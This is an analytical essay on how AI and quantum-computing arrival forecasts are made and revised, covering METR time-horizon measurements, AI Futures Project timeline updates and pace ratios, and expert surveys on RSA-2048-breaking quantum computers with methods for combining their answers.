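METR's original measurements showed the horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, but warned that this figure could be due to METR's choice of tasks. METR (2026) acknowledges that the trend is somewhat sensitive to the mix of tasks.

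The new version made recent estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. With a four-month doubling time, that reduces the gap between the two from about nine months of progress to five. But of the 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest.

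In March 2026, METR made a correction that lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The effect on forecast dates is small. If the horizon had been doubling every four months for two years, a 20% cut to the latest model's horizon alone would set it back by a third of a doubling, or 1.3 months, and lengthen the doubling time to 4.2 months. With 11 doublings still to go, the total delay would be about four months.

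The shortage of long tasks is a bigger problem. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. METR considers Time Horizon 1.1 estimates above 16 hours unreliable. Once an AI succeeds on most of the longest tasks, its 50% point lies beyond the data, and the estimate depends on how steeply the curve falls there.

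For example, suppose an AI succeeds on 70% of 16-hour tasks. The left side of METR's equation is then 0.85. Results on 16-hour tasks alone can't determine β, and the 50% horizon would be about 33 hours if β is 0.8 but about 113 hours if β is 0.3.

METR's readings for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, had an even wider range: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and over 270 hours. METR did not consider them robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, which is 4.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, using the highest instead of the lowest moves a forecast by a year and a half, as far as Kokotajlo's median moved in April.

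Nguyen and Fithian found a different problem, with short tasks. METR assumes that each doubling of task length makes tasks harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this straight-line relationship with a flexible curve shared by all 26 AIs in the data, and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their model also predicted held-out results better than METR's did.

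They do not challenge the exponential growth in METR's chart, but their result is a reason to be careful with a doubling time based on AIs that crossed the easy stretch. The April 2025 model started from a horizon of 15 minutes, which is in the middle of that stretch. If early doublings were unusually easy, later ones could take longer than the early trend implies.

### August 2026: new anchors and a narrower question

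In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added the uplift and revenue anchors and reported slightly earlier dates than before.

The small net change in the medians combined several larger changes. Correcting the double counting of AI's help made the dates later. A forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research led Lifland to expect AI's research taste to improve faster. The model also began to include the time needed to retrain an AI before it benefits from better software, which mostly affects the period after the Automated Coder.

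Halstead also used his own judgement to adjust the model's result. The model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which still left his median before 2030.

The forecasting question also changed. AI Futures Project stated that its forecasts now assume development goes as fast as technically feasible. Its supporting documents had implied that the forecasters allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but some forecasters had not. The April and August dates may therefore rest on different assumptions, and the difference may vary between forecasters.

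Suppose there is a 20% chance that governments or companies slow AI enough to delay the Automated Coder past January 2030. Halstead's 60% chance that it arrives before then would apply only to the other 80% of cases, so the overall chance would be 0.8 × 60%, or 48%. His median would move from before January 2030 to after it without any new evidence about AI.

### Scoring a scenario against events

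The AI Futures Project also checks its forecasts without using the model, by a method Kokotajlo described in August. A forecaster writes a detailed scenario, waits, and checks whether events are following it. If they are, the forecaster estimates how fast they are moving relative to the scenario (the pace ratio, p) and adjusts the remaining dates to match. A ratio of 0.5 means that events have moved half as fast as in the scenario.

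OpenAI's valuation gives a simple example. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, had leading AI companies reaching valuations of $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that valuation by October. The rise took about six months instead of the scenario's two, so the pace ratio was about a third.

If the scenario starts in year t₀ and places an event in year Tₛ, the adjusted date is

T = t₀ + (Tₛ − t₀) / p

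The August post applied this to the Automated Coder, which *AI 2027* placed at the start of 2027. The scenario's clock started at 2025.25. With a pace ratio of 75%, the calculation is

(2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 + 2025.25 = 2027.58

which is mid-2027. Other ratios give these dates:

| Pace ratio | Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| 60% | early 2028 |
| 65% | late 2027 |
| 75% | mid-2027 |
| 90% | early 2027 |

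Four months of the delay had already happened by the August post, because events moving at 75% of the scenario's pace had only reached its position for April 2026. The other three months come from assuming that the rest of the scenario will also go slowly. If events had matched the scenario's pace from August onwards, the date would have been about May 2027.

The ratio depends on how the forecasters average the metrics. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, first published a figure of about 65% in February. They averaged by category, which gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered this a worse measure.

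Some of the metrics also needed interpretation. *AI 2027* came with a graph of expected time horizons that contained an error. Actual horizons grew 1.04 times as fast as the April 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as the graph showed. Revenue was clearer. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, compared with a prediction of $18 billion.

In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the ratio to about 75% after a preliminary look at new data, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. By then they had dropped predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power from the list of metrics, and left out the computing power of China's leading company because they had too little data. They also scored public and internal AI separately for how much each speeds up software research.

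The forecasters called these changes minor, but they dropped at least one benchmark on which their prediction had clearly missed. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. Old predictions are weaker evidence of the current pace, so there is a case for removing them. Even so, the forecasters could also have published the August ratio using the February list of metrics, which would have shown how much of the rise came from new data.

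The newsletter Second Thoughts later pointed out that in February the speedup in AI research was only 17% of the predicted level. It argued that the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres, which are not directly related to what AI can do in practice. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI company revenue had since overtaken the prediction. The AI Futures Project attributes the 17% to having lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. Because the starting point was wrong, a single pace ratio is hard to interpret.

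The metric furthest behind in August was public awareness of AI, which the forecasters called their biggest error. Public awareness is a fair test of the scenario as a whole, but it is little help in predicting when the Automated Coder will arrive, since public attention doesn't make AI improve faster.

The published date moved a year earlier between February and August, from mid-2028 to mid-2027, but the higher ratio accounts for only about four months of that. In February, a ratio of 65% gave late 2027, which Lifland and Kokotajlo adjusted to mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow. The August calculation has no such adjustment.

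Kokotajlo brought his own August forecast forward by one month because of the pace ratio. A one-month change seems about right for a method so sensitive to the choice of metrics, especially since the scenario and the model, which he helped write, both reflect his beliefs.

### November 2026: one report moves the date by years

The forecasters made their largest revision less than three months later, after METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

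Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) published their response, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days later and warned that they had written it quickly. They converted METR's figures into a 1.7-fold speedup from AI alone, close to 2^0.8, or 1.74. This is a bigger effect than making staff 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. The August forecasts had given such a speedup in November less than a 4% chance, even with Kokotajlo's parameters, the most aggressive.

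All the forecasters now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. This is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder, which they had used before, but their August forecasts covered both, so the dates can be compared. Lifland's forecast moved from about 2030 to 2027. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

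They reached these dates in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of AI's help | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only model runs that match the 1.7-fold speedup | February 2027 |

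The last method is a direct form of Bayesian updating. The forecasters run the old model many times, discard every run that doesn't match the observation, and read the dates from the rest. But if fewer than 4% of runs reach the observed speedup, the result depends on a small group of unusual runs. AI's help tends to grow very quickly in these runs, so they also predict very quick growth afterwards.

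The forecasters found signs of this. When they required runs to match a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 as well as the November figure, the dates became later. A rise from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means the gain above 1 doubled every three months or slightly more, but it typically grew even faster in the runs that matched only the November figure.

The size of the update also depends on METR's uncertainty. Suppose the model's median for November had been a 1.2-fold speedup, with a 4% chance of 1.7 or more. If METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is a 90% interval, and the estimate of AI's share is at least as certain, the formula for weighting a noisy observation gives a new estimate of about 1.4. Treating 1.7 as exact would move the estimate more than twice as far. The main argument for a new estimate above 1.4 is that such a surprising result casts doubt on the old model, so the model's prediction deserves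 less weight. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no strong conclusions.

Outsiders can't settle the matter from METR's evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but thought some people were overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He also argued that forecasters should have made much of this update months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast their internal work was going. If the forecasters could have predicted roughly what METR would find, their August dates should have reflected it. In April they had given company researchers' claims only a little weight, partly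 because many other researchers expected slower progress.

The size of the revisions alone does not show that anyone updated badly. Lifland's median moved about two and a half years later, then two years earlier, then three years earlier. The squares of these moves add up to about 19, which is what a rational forecaster with an initial standard deviation of 4.4 years would produce on average. Lifland's uncertainty was much wider than that, as in December 2025 he gave a 10% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive after 2085. This check is rough because the milestones changed and the test applies to means, not medians.

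The report also changed the comparison with *AI 2027*. Lifland and colleagues calculated that a 1.7-fold speedup put reality five months ahead of the scenario, whereas in February AI's contribution to software research had been one of the metrics furthest behind. Overall progress and software research are closely related but different quantities, so a pace ratio can change greatly when forecasters measure AI's contribution in a new way.

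### When the main indicator stops measuring

METR's chart gained no new points between May 2026 and the November forecast. A modeller can still use the last readings, but only as lower bounds. If METR can tell that a horizon exceeds 16 hours but not by how much, the modeller should discard the runs in which that horizon is 16 hours or less and keep the rest in their original proportions.

Learning only that the time horizon has passed a threshold usually changes the forecast less than a precise reading would. Suppose a model gave an 80% chance that the horizon would pass 16 hours by now, and a 50% chance of an Automated Coder by the end of 2028. Even if every run with an Automated Coder by that date also passes 16 hours by now, the result raises the 50% to at most 62.5% (50/80).

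The forecast may also become less certain. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should narrow its range of dates, one of the forecasters replied that it should on average, but that the range could widen if progress was disappointing. Later dates fall in years when computing power and staff grow more slowly, which spreads out the possible dates.

Replacing the indicator works best if the old and new ones overlap for a while. In August the forecasters ran the horizon, uplift and revenue methods side by side, so readers could see that switching between them made little difference. METR's estimate of overall progress at Anthropic had no comparable history, so the forecasters needed an earlier figure, such as the 1.2 for May, to calculate a growth rate before they could extend a trend.

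METR has meanwhile extended the old indicator, releasing new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities kept growing exponentially, but the AIs were weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

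That result matters for the November forecasts, which depend heavily on research taste. In August, Halstead had cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste on tasks with checkable answers. If AI's judgement is much worse when answers can't be checked quickly, a trend based on checkable tasks will give too early a date for a Superhuman AI Researcher.

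Records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents raised their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend, but it started from a far lower level.

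The same fit gives an 80% horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so reliable performance hardly improved. Each figure is extrapolated from two data points to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But the figures fit the argument in Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

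A modeller can decide in advance when to stop trusting an indicator, for example by treating a horizon only as a lower bound once credible readings for the same AI differ by more than a factor of four. At a four-month doubling time, a factor of four means eight months of uncertainty in the date. The readings for GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of at least 24, so a modeller using this rule would have switched in June, before anyone knew whether switching would bring the date forward or push it back.

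## How do these models compare with expert surveys?

When modellers stop trusting an indicator, they have to use judgement instead. Expert surveys rely on judgement from the start, and each respondent decides what matters. Their answers can look close to a model's dates and still contradict the model. In Grover and colleagues' hardware-only simulation, about 95% of the dates for breaking RSA-2048 fall by 2035, while in the longest-running survey of quantum specialists, the estimated chance is 28% to 49% within ten years.

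### Who answers the quantum survey, and how

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian body that studies financial risk, has published its Quantum Threat Timeline survey with the company evolutionQ every year since 2019. evolutionQ is Mosca's company and sells quantum-safe security products, as Mosca and Piani (2024) disclose in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*. They choose whom to survey from a list of over a hundred leading researchers and try to keep the 2019 group. In 2024, 32 people answered, most at universities, and 14 had answered every edition.

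The main question has not changed. How likely is it that someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours within 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years? Respondents pick one of seven bands for each period. To get an average, Mosca and Piani replace each band with its lowest value for a "pessimistic" reading and its highest for an "optimistic" one. (As in Project Eleven's report, optimism means fast progress in quantum computing.)

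| Answer | Lowest value | Highest value | Experts choosing it for ten years, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely unlikely | 0% | 1% | 4 |
| Very unlikely | 1% | 5% | 11 |
| Unlikely | 5% | 30% | 7 |
| About 50% | 30% | 70% | 5 |
| Likely | 70% | 95% | 3 |
| Very likely | 95% | 99% | 2 |
| Extremely likely | 99% | 100% | 0 |

The lowest values in the experts' bands add up to 596 percentage points, an average of 19% per expert, and the highest add up to 1,102, an average of 34%. The range from 19% to 34% reflects only the width of the bands and is not a margin of error. The experts disagree far more than that, with four below 1% and two above 95%. The middle respondent chose "unlikely". The five most confident experts account for two-thirds of the lower average.

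The bands are deliberately narrow at the ends and wide in the middle. Mosca and Piani argue that for a very damaging event, a risk manager cares more about a rise from under 1% to a few per cent than about a rise from just under 30% to just over it. But someone who thinks the chance is about 30% could reasonably tick either of two bands, and might tick the other next year.

Recalculating the averages from the published counts reveals one discrepancy. For the five-year period, the report's summary table lists four experts choosing "very unlikely" and seven "unlikely", but its appendix lists five and six. The appendix counts give the published optimistic figure of 14%, while those in the summary table give 15%.

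### What a new edition can show

Survey estimates are updated when someone runs the survey again. The 2025 edition, dated March 2026, raised the ten-year range from 19–34% to 28–49%, and Mosca and Piani report that the experts believe the timeline has accelerated. It may have, but the numbers could also have risen for reasons other than new evidence.

Another factor is the date of the survey. "Within ten years" meant 2034 in the 2024 edition and means a later year now, so the percentage should rise even if nobody changes their mind about any particular year. According to Mosca and Piani's executive summary, the optimistic five-year figure rose from 11% in 2023 to 14% in 2024. But in 2023 the experts gave 11% for 2028 and 31% for 2033, which implies about 15% for 2029. A year later they gave 14% for 2029, so their forecast for that year hardly changed even though the five-year figure rose.

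The same calculation makes the latest rise less dramatic. In 2024 the optimistic averages were 34% for ten years and 62% for fifteen, which implies about 40% for eleven years. The implied pessimistic figure for eleven years was about 23%. If the new survey came a year later, the moving window alone accounts for roughly two-fifths of the rise.

The panel also shrank, from 37 people in 2023 to 32 in 2024 and 26 in the latest edition. Marin Ivezic, the consultant who reviewed Project Eleven's report, gives the latest ten-year answers in an April 2026 article. Seven experts chose about 50%, and six chose a higher band, including one "very likely" and one "extremely likely". Six chose "unlikely", and seven chose one of the two lowest bands. These counts reproduce the published range.

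The optimistic average of 26 people rose by 15 percentage points, which is more than two or three of them could have caused by changing bands. Even the widest band change, from "unlikely" to "about 50%", adds only 1.5 points per person. Ivezic worries that so few people could cause headline-grabbing swings, but this rise required more of them.

A change in who answered is a more serious possibility. Suppose the six most sceptical people in the 2024 survey had dropped out, nobody had joined, and everyone else had kept the same beliefs about every calendar year. A year later the ten-year range would have been about 28% to 48%, almost the published result. I doubt this happened, because it requires the most extreme departures possible. But it shows that we can't tell from the two published ranges alone whether any expert changed their mind.

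Mosca and Piani report separately on groups of people who answered the survey repeatedly. In the 2024 edition, those groups' forecasts were more consistent from year to year than the whole panel's, once the forecasts were lined up by calendar year. Mosca and Piani also warn that small panels and wide bands can produce spurious trends.

Even when experts change their minds, the survey doesn't record which quantity they revised. Respondents to the latest edition praised Google's error-correction results and Gidney's reduction of the qubit count to under a million, but nobody said how many percentage points each result moved their estimate. If Gidney's estimate contained an error, a modeller could restore the old target and recompute the date, whereas correcting the survey would require asking everyone again.

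Surveys are also slow. Ivezic points out that several papers lowering the estimated resources for an attack appeared within weeks of the survey's close, so its technical inputs were out of date on publication. A model can be rerun the same day, though that doesn't guarantee a better answer. One of those papers, on the Pinnacle architecture, estimated that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits could break RSA-2048. In Grover and colleagues' channel model, needing fewer physical qubits per logical qubit would speed up the code-efficiency channel, which isn't the binding one, so the forecast date wouldn't change.

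### Figures that changed in the retelling

Other writers often quote the survey's numbers without their year or range. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI*, cite the 2024 edition as giving a 34% chance by 2034, based on 47 experts. The percentage and year are right for the optimistic reading, but Mothukuri and Parizi omit the pessimistic 19%, and Mosca and Piani surveyed 32 experts, not 47.

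Mothukuri and Parizi also write that the estimate had doubled from 17% for the same date in the 2022 edition, and that estimates have risen uniformly over the years. The 2024 report contradicts this, describing forecasts for a given calendar year as roughly compatible from one edition to the next. According to Ivezic, the surveys from 2019 to 2021 gave higher chances for the mid-2030s than later surveys did.

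Grover and colleagues have the opposite problem in their table comparing the model with outside forecasts, where they keep the 34% but give it for 2030. In the 2024 survey, 34% is the optimistic figure for ten years ahead. Interpolating between the five- and ten-year answers gives about 8% to 18% for 2030. The wrong year makes the survey look much closer to the model's earliest dates, around 2030, than it is.

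Ivezic makes a smaller error, writing that the pessimistic ten-year figure rose from 14% to 28%. It rose from 19% to 28%, an increase of about half rather than a doubling. The 14% is the optimistic five-year figure.

Anyone citing the survey could easily avoid all four errors by giving the event, the period, the year of the survey, both readings and the number of experts. A planner who puts 34% by 2030 into Mosca's inequality would conclude that data needing protection until 2030 faces a one-in-three risk, but even on the optimistic reading the risk is less than one in five.

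### Surveys about AI ask about different events

For AI, the wording of the event matters even more. The Automated Coder milestone covers one kind of work at one company, whereas most surveys are about when AI will do nearly everything.

| Survey | Event | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April–May 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if it happens before 2100 |
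| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, same survey | The same | 2047, on the same condition |
| AI Impacts, answers from 2023 | Machines outperform people at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts, answers from December 2024 | The same kind of milestone | 2042 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | The first general AI system, with a robotics requirement | October 2032 |

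The first two medians come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), and they need converting before anyone compares them with the rest. The median respondent gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree AGI exists before 2100. The 2050 date applies only within that 80%. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 50%, or 40%, and the date by which the overall chance reaches 50% is later than 2050. (This is approximate, because the two medians may come from different people.)

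AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who publish AI papers, has shown that forecasts depend heavily on how the question is phrased. Sarma and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey, the median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. The second milestone also requires companies to adopt the machines, but that hardly explains a 69-year gap. Different framings of the same milestone moved the answers by 10 to 15 years.

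New evidence also changes the answers. Between two AI Impacts surveys a year apart, the first median moved 13 years earlier and the second moved 48 years earlier. It would be odd for one year's news to move one date almost four times as far as the other if respondents had a coherent picture of AI progress, so I trust the direction of such changes more than their size.

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it on any day, so an observer can see whether the median moved in the week a new model was released. The observer can only guess why it moved, and the group of forecasters can change from one week to the next.

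For comparison, in April 2026 Kokotajlo and Lifland of the AI Futures Project had median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder, and their November update implied even earlier dates. An AI that beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation must be able to program, so the Automated Coder should come first or at about the same time. Someone could consistently expect the Automated Coder in 2030 and AGI in 2050 if they believed that management, law, medicine and the other non-physical occupations would take another 20 years.

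The underlying disagreement is about how quickly AGI would follow automated coding. The AI Futures forecasters expect automated programmers and researchers to speed up everything that follows, so they consider a 20-year gap very unlikely. If a survey covers only AGI, its results don't show whether a respondent doubts that coding will be automated soon or doubts that the rest will follow quickly. Asking the same people for dates for both automated coding and AGI would separate these doubts.

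Metaculus's median forecast date for a "weakly general" AI system is close to many forecasts for the Automated Coder, but neither event implies the other. A system could pass a fixed set of general tests and still be unable to replace a company's programmers.

The quantum case has a milder version of the same mismatch. The survey's machine must finish in 24 hours, whereas Grover and colleagues count an attack as feasible at one month. Cutting a month to a day requires a further speedup of 1.48 powers of ten. Their model multiplies the hardware driver by 0.92 for RSA-2048, so the driver must rise by 1.48 / 0.92, or about 1.6, from 3.9 to 5.5. That moves the hardware-only date from 2032.5 to 2033.9. If the simulation's inputs are spread evenly over their published ranges, the share of dates by 2035 falls from about 95% to about two-thirds. Matching the definitions therefore removes a large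 part of the gap, but the model's share is still well above the survey's 28% to 49%.

### What experts can weigh that a formula leaves out

Much of the remaining gap comes from possibilities the model excludes, since its ranges produce a machine by 2038 in every run. In the 2024 survey, the experts' average estimate of the chance of a machine within 30 years was only 77% to 92%, and four of the 32 experts put the chance below 70%.

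Mosca and Piani asked what could cause such a long delay. The experts took engineering difficulty most seriously, because scaling up might prove impractical even though no law of physics forbids it. The second-ranked cause, which they took much less seriously, was that known physical effects could do more damage than expected. One respondent mentioned cosmic rays. Others raised economic and social conditions. One expert never gave a probability above 50% for any period, explaining that within 20 to 25 years someone will either have built the machine or have understood what prevents it.

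That last answer is hard to reproduce with a growth rate. A steady exponential always reaches its target eventually, so lowering r can postpone the machine but can't express a chance that nobody ever builds it. The simplest repair is to add a probability, q, that some obstacle stops progress for good. If the rest of the model gives a chance P(t) of arrival by year t, the combined forecast is

(1 − q) · P(t)

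With q at 15%, a 95% chance by 2035 becomes 81%, and the chance by any later year cannot exceed 85%. The data used to estimate the growth rate provide almost no information about q, so estimating it requires asking hardware experts.

Experts can also consider work that nobody has published. Ivezic reports that of the 22 respondents to the latest survey who commented on covert research, a majority thought it could shift the timeline by two years or more, and 27% by more than three. A model couldn't base a parameter for covert research on a public roadmap. But the experts aren't well placed to know either, unless some of them have seen classified work. Ivezic notes that the panel had no members based in China and few from national laboratories.

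Experts can consider everything relevant and still give a vague worry far too much or too little weight, and nobody can find that mistake by reading "unlikely" on a survey form. Several respondents said they find the question extremely hard, one because there are so few examples of engineering efforts that overcame difficulties on this scale.

### Combining the answers

Averaging experts' probabilities gives each expert an equal chance of being right. Suppose one expert is certain a machine will arrive in 2032 and another is certain it will arrive in 2042. Averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance that it arrives by the end of any given year from 2032 to 2041, which preserves the disagreement. Averaging their dates instead gives 2037, which both experts rule out.

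Some forecasters average the logarithms of the odds instead. For two experts at 2% and 50%, the ordinary average is 26%. Their odds are 1 to 49 and 1 to 1, whose geometric mean is 1 to 7, so the log-odds method gives 12.5%. This method gives more weight to very low and very high answers, which is reasonable if people chose them carefully. It can't use the survey's pessimistic values unchanged, because a single expert at 0% would make the combined forecast 0%.

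Equal weights also give a poor forecaster as much influence as a good one. The statistician Roger Cooke developed a method, usually called the classical model, that weights experts by tested performance. Experts answer seed questions, which ask for quantities the organiser knows or will soon learn, and give a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. The organiser scores each expert's calibration and informativeness. For a well-calibrated expert, the true value falls below the 5th percentile 5% of the time, in each of the two middle ranges 45% of the time, and above the 95th percentile 5% of the time. An informative expert gives narrow ranges. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score falls below a cutoff.

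The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would miss by at least as much. With 20 seed questions, an expert whose results fall 1, 9, 9 and 1 in the four ranges gets the maximum score of 1. An overconfident expert might get 4, 6, 6 and 4, because eight true answers fell outside ranges that should have missed only two. If sᵢ is the observed share in each range and pᵢ the expected share, the test statistic is

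2 · N · Σ sᵢ · ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

This is 12.4 for the overconfident expert, which gives a score of about 0.006. With only ten questions and the same proportions, the score would be about 0.1, so it would be hard to tell overconfidence from bad luck with a short test.

Neither the quantum survey nor the AI surveys described here weights its published headline figure in this way. Suitable test questions are hard to find because no quantum computer has yet broken RSA, so there are no past cases to test experts on. Survey organisers could instead use questions that will be resolved within a year or two, such as what the lowest published logical error rate will be.

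Mosca and Piani already ask a similar question. Each expert names the next experimental milestone they consider most important and gives the chance of reaching it within 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15 years. Because the experts choose different milestones, some may have harder forecasts to make than others, so their results aren't directly comparable. Asking everyone a few of the same questions would fix that with little extra effort. It is uncertain whether skill at one-year hardware forecasts carries over to ten-year forecasts, so I would use weights based on that skill cautiously, alongside the simple average.

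No weighting scheme can turn 26 people who read the same papers into 26 separate sources of evidence. If the errors of n equally good forecasters have an average correlation of c, their average is worth as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1) · c)

independent forecasters. For 26 experts with a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Adding another 26 people from the same conferences would barely change it.

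### How judgements become model inputs

Models don't avoid expert judgement. They collect it in different places, usually from fewer people and with less procedure than a survey.

Many parameter ranges are the modellers' own opinions. Grover and colleagues give low, central and high values for their acceleration factors, as an expert might in an interview, but they apparently consulted no one else in setting them. The AI Futures forecasters likewise choose distributions for quantities that nobody has measured. Entering a judgement as a parameter lets readers see it and replace it, but doesn't make the judgement any better.

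Other judgements enter after the model has run. One is Halstead's August cut to his model's chances of an Automated Coder by 2030 and by 2035. A reader who wants to argue with such an adjustment needs to know what it assumes. One possibility is a mixture in which the model is right with 80% probability, and the other 20% belongs to a slower world:

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

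In that slower world, there is a 20% chance of an Automated Coder by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Halstead didn't publish his adjustment in this form. If he had, readers could update it on new evidence in the ordinary way, because each year without an Automated Coder would shift weight towards the slower world.

A third route takes the survey's results as the model. *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, a draft from October 2026, estimates how much an organisation loses by postponing each part of its migration. It needs a probability of arrival for every year, not just for years 10 and 15, so it draws a smooth curve through those two published points. The curve is a Weibull distribution, a standard formula for waiting times:

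F(t) = 1 − e^(−(t/a)^b)

F(t) is the chance that a CRQC exists within t years, a stretches the curve in time and b sets its shape. Two points determine both. If y = −ln(1 − F), then

b = ln(y₂ / y₁) / ln(t₂ / t₁)

For the optimistic reading, F is 49% at 10 years and 70% at 15. The values of y are 0.673 and 1.204, so b is 1.43 and a is 13.2 years, which gives a median of 10.2 years. The pessimistic points, 28% and 51%, give a median of 14.8 years.

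The draft states that values beyond 15 years are extrapolations and that the formula is not meant to describe how quantum computers actually arrive. The 2024 survey can be used to test the extrapolation because its published counts cover five periods. The table shows the same formula fitted to the 10- and 15-year averages from 2024 and compares the resulting curve with the experts' answers for the other periods.

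| Period | Pessimistic: curve | Pessimistic: experts | Optimistic: curve | Optimistic: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 5% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 20 years | 59% | 60% | 83% | 82% |
| 30 years | 88% | 77% | 98% | 92% |

The curve fits the experts' estimates well at 20 years but is too high at 30, because a Weibull distribution must eventually reach 100% and some experts doubt that the machine will ever exist. It also understates the probability that optimists give to a surprisingly early arrival. Fitting the curve to all five points and capping it below 100% would correct most of these errors.

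The errors may not matter much for the draft's own purpose. In its four case studies, the arrival date explains only 3% to 17% of the uncertainty in the quantum part of the cost, while the value of the data and how quickly it turns over explain 73% to 91%. However, an organisation protecting records for 50 years relies much more on the extrapolated part of the curve than one protecting them for ten.

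### When agreement is independent support

Grover and colleagues report that their dates are consistent with five outside sources: the Global Risk Institute's survey, timetables from NIST and the US National Security Agency, IBM's plans, and work by Google and Gidney. They call the sources independent and the agreement "convergent support rather than proof".

Two of the five can't support the model because they are inputs to it. IBM's roadmap supplies the growth rate for logical qubits, and Gidney's estimate supplies the target. The model will therefore agree with IBM's roadmap even if IBM is years late. The two government timetables are deadlines for replacing encryption. Officials set them with migration costs and safety margins in mind, so a 2035 deadline doesn't mean that anyone forecast a quantum computer for 2035.

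That leaves the survey, which is only partly independent because its respondents know the company roadmaps and several cited Gidney's paper. More importantly, it agrees poorly with the model. Counting from the end of 2025, the medians of the cost-of-delay curves fall in about 2036 and 2040, against the simulation's 2033. Those dates might count as rough agreement, but the probabilities differ enough to change a decision. A planner who acts only on a risk above 60% would start migrating based on the model's figure for 2035 but wait based on the survey's.

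Agreement between a model and a survey is stronger evidence when they could easily have disagreed. Suppose each has a standard error of four years. If their errors are unrelated, averaging the two estimates reduces the standard error to 2.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8 because both estimates depend on the same roadmap, averaging reduces it only to 3.8 years. If a modeller adjusted the parameters until the output matched the survey, the agreement provides no additional evidence.

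Mosca and Piani describe a better test. In 2020, Sevilla and Riedel extrapolated past progress in superconducting quantum computers to estimate when one could break RSA-2048. Their dates were broadly comparable to those of the experts surveyed in 2019, but later. The two estimates weren't fully independent, because the experts had watched the same devices being built, and the record of those devices was short. But the extrapolation used only devices that had already been built, so it didn't depend on companies keeping their promises. Its later dates therefore gave readers a specific reason to ask whether the experts were relying on those promises too much.

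## How do these models compare with resource-estimate studies?

Both Project Eleven and Grover et al. took their target from *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, by Craig Gidney of Google. Project Eleven calls such a resource estimate the demand side of the model and hardware progress the supply side.

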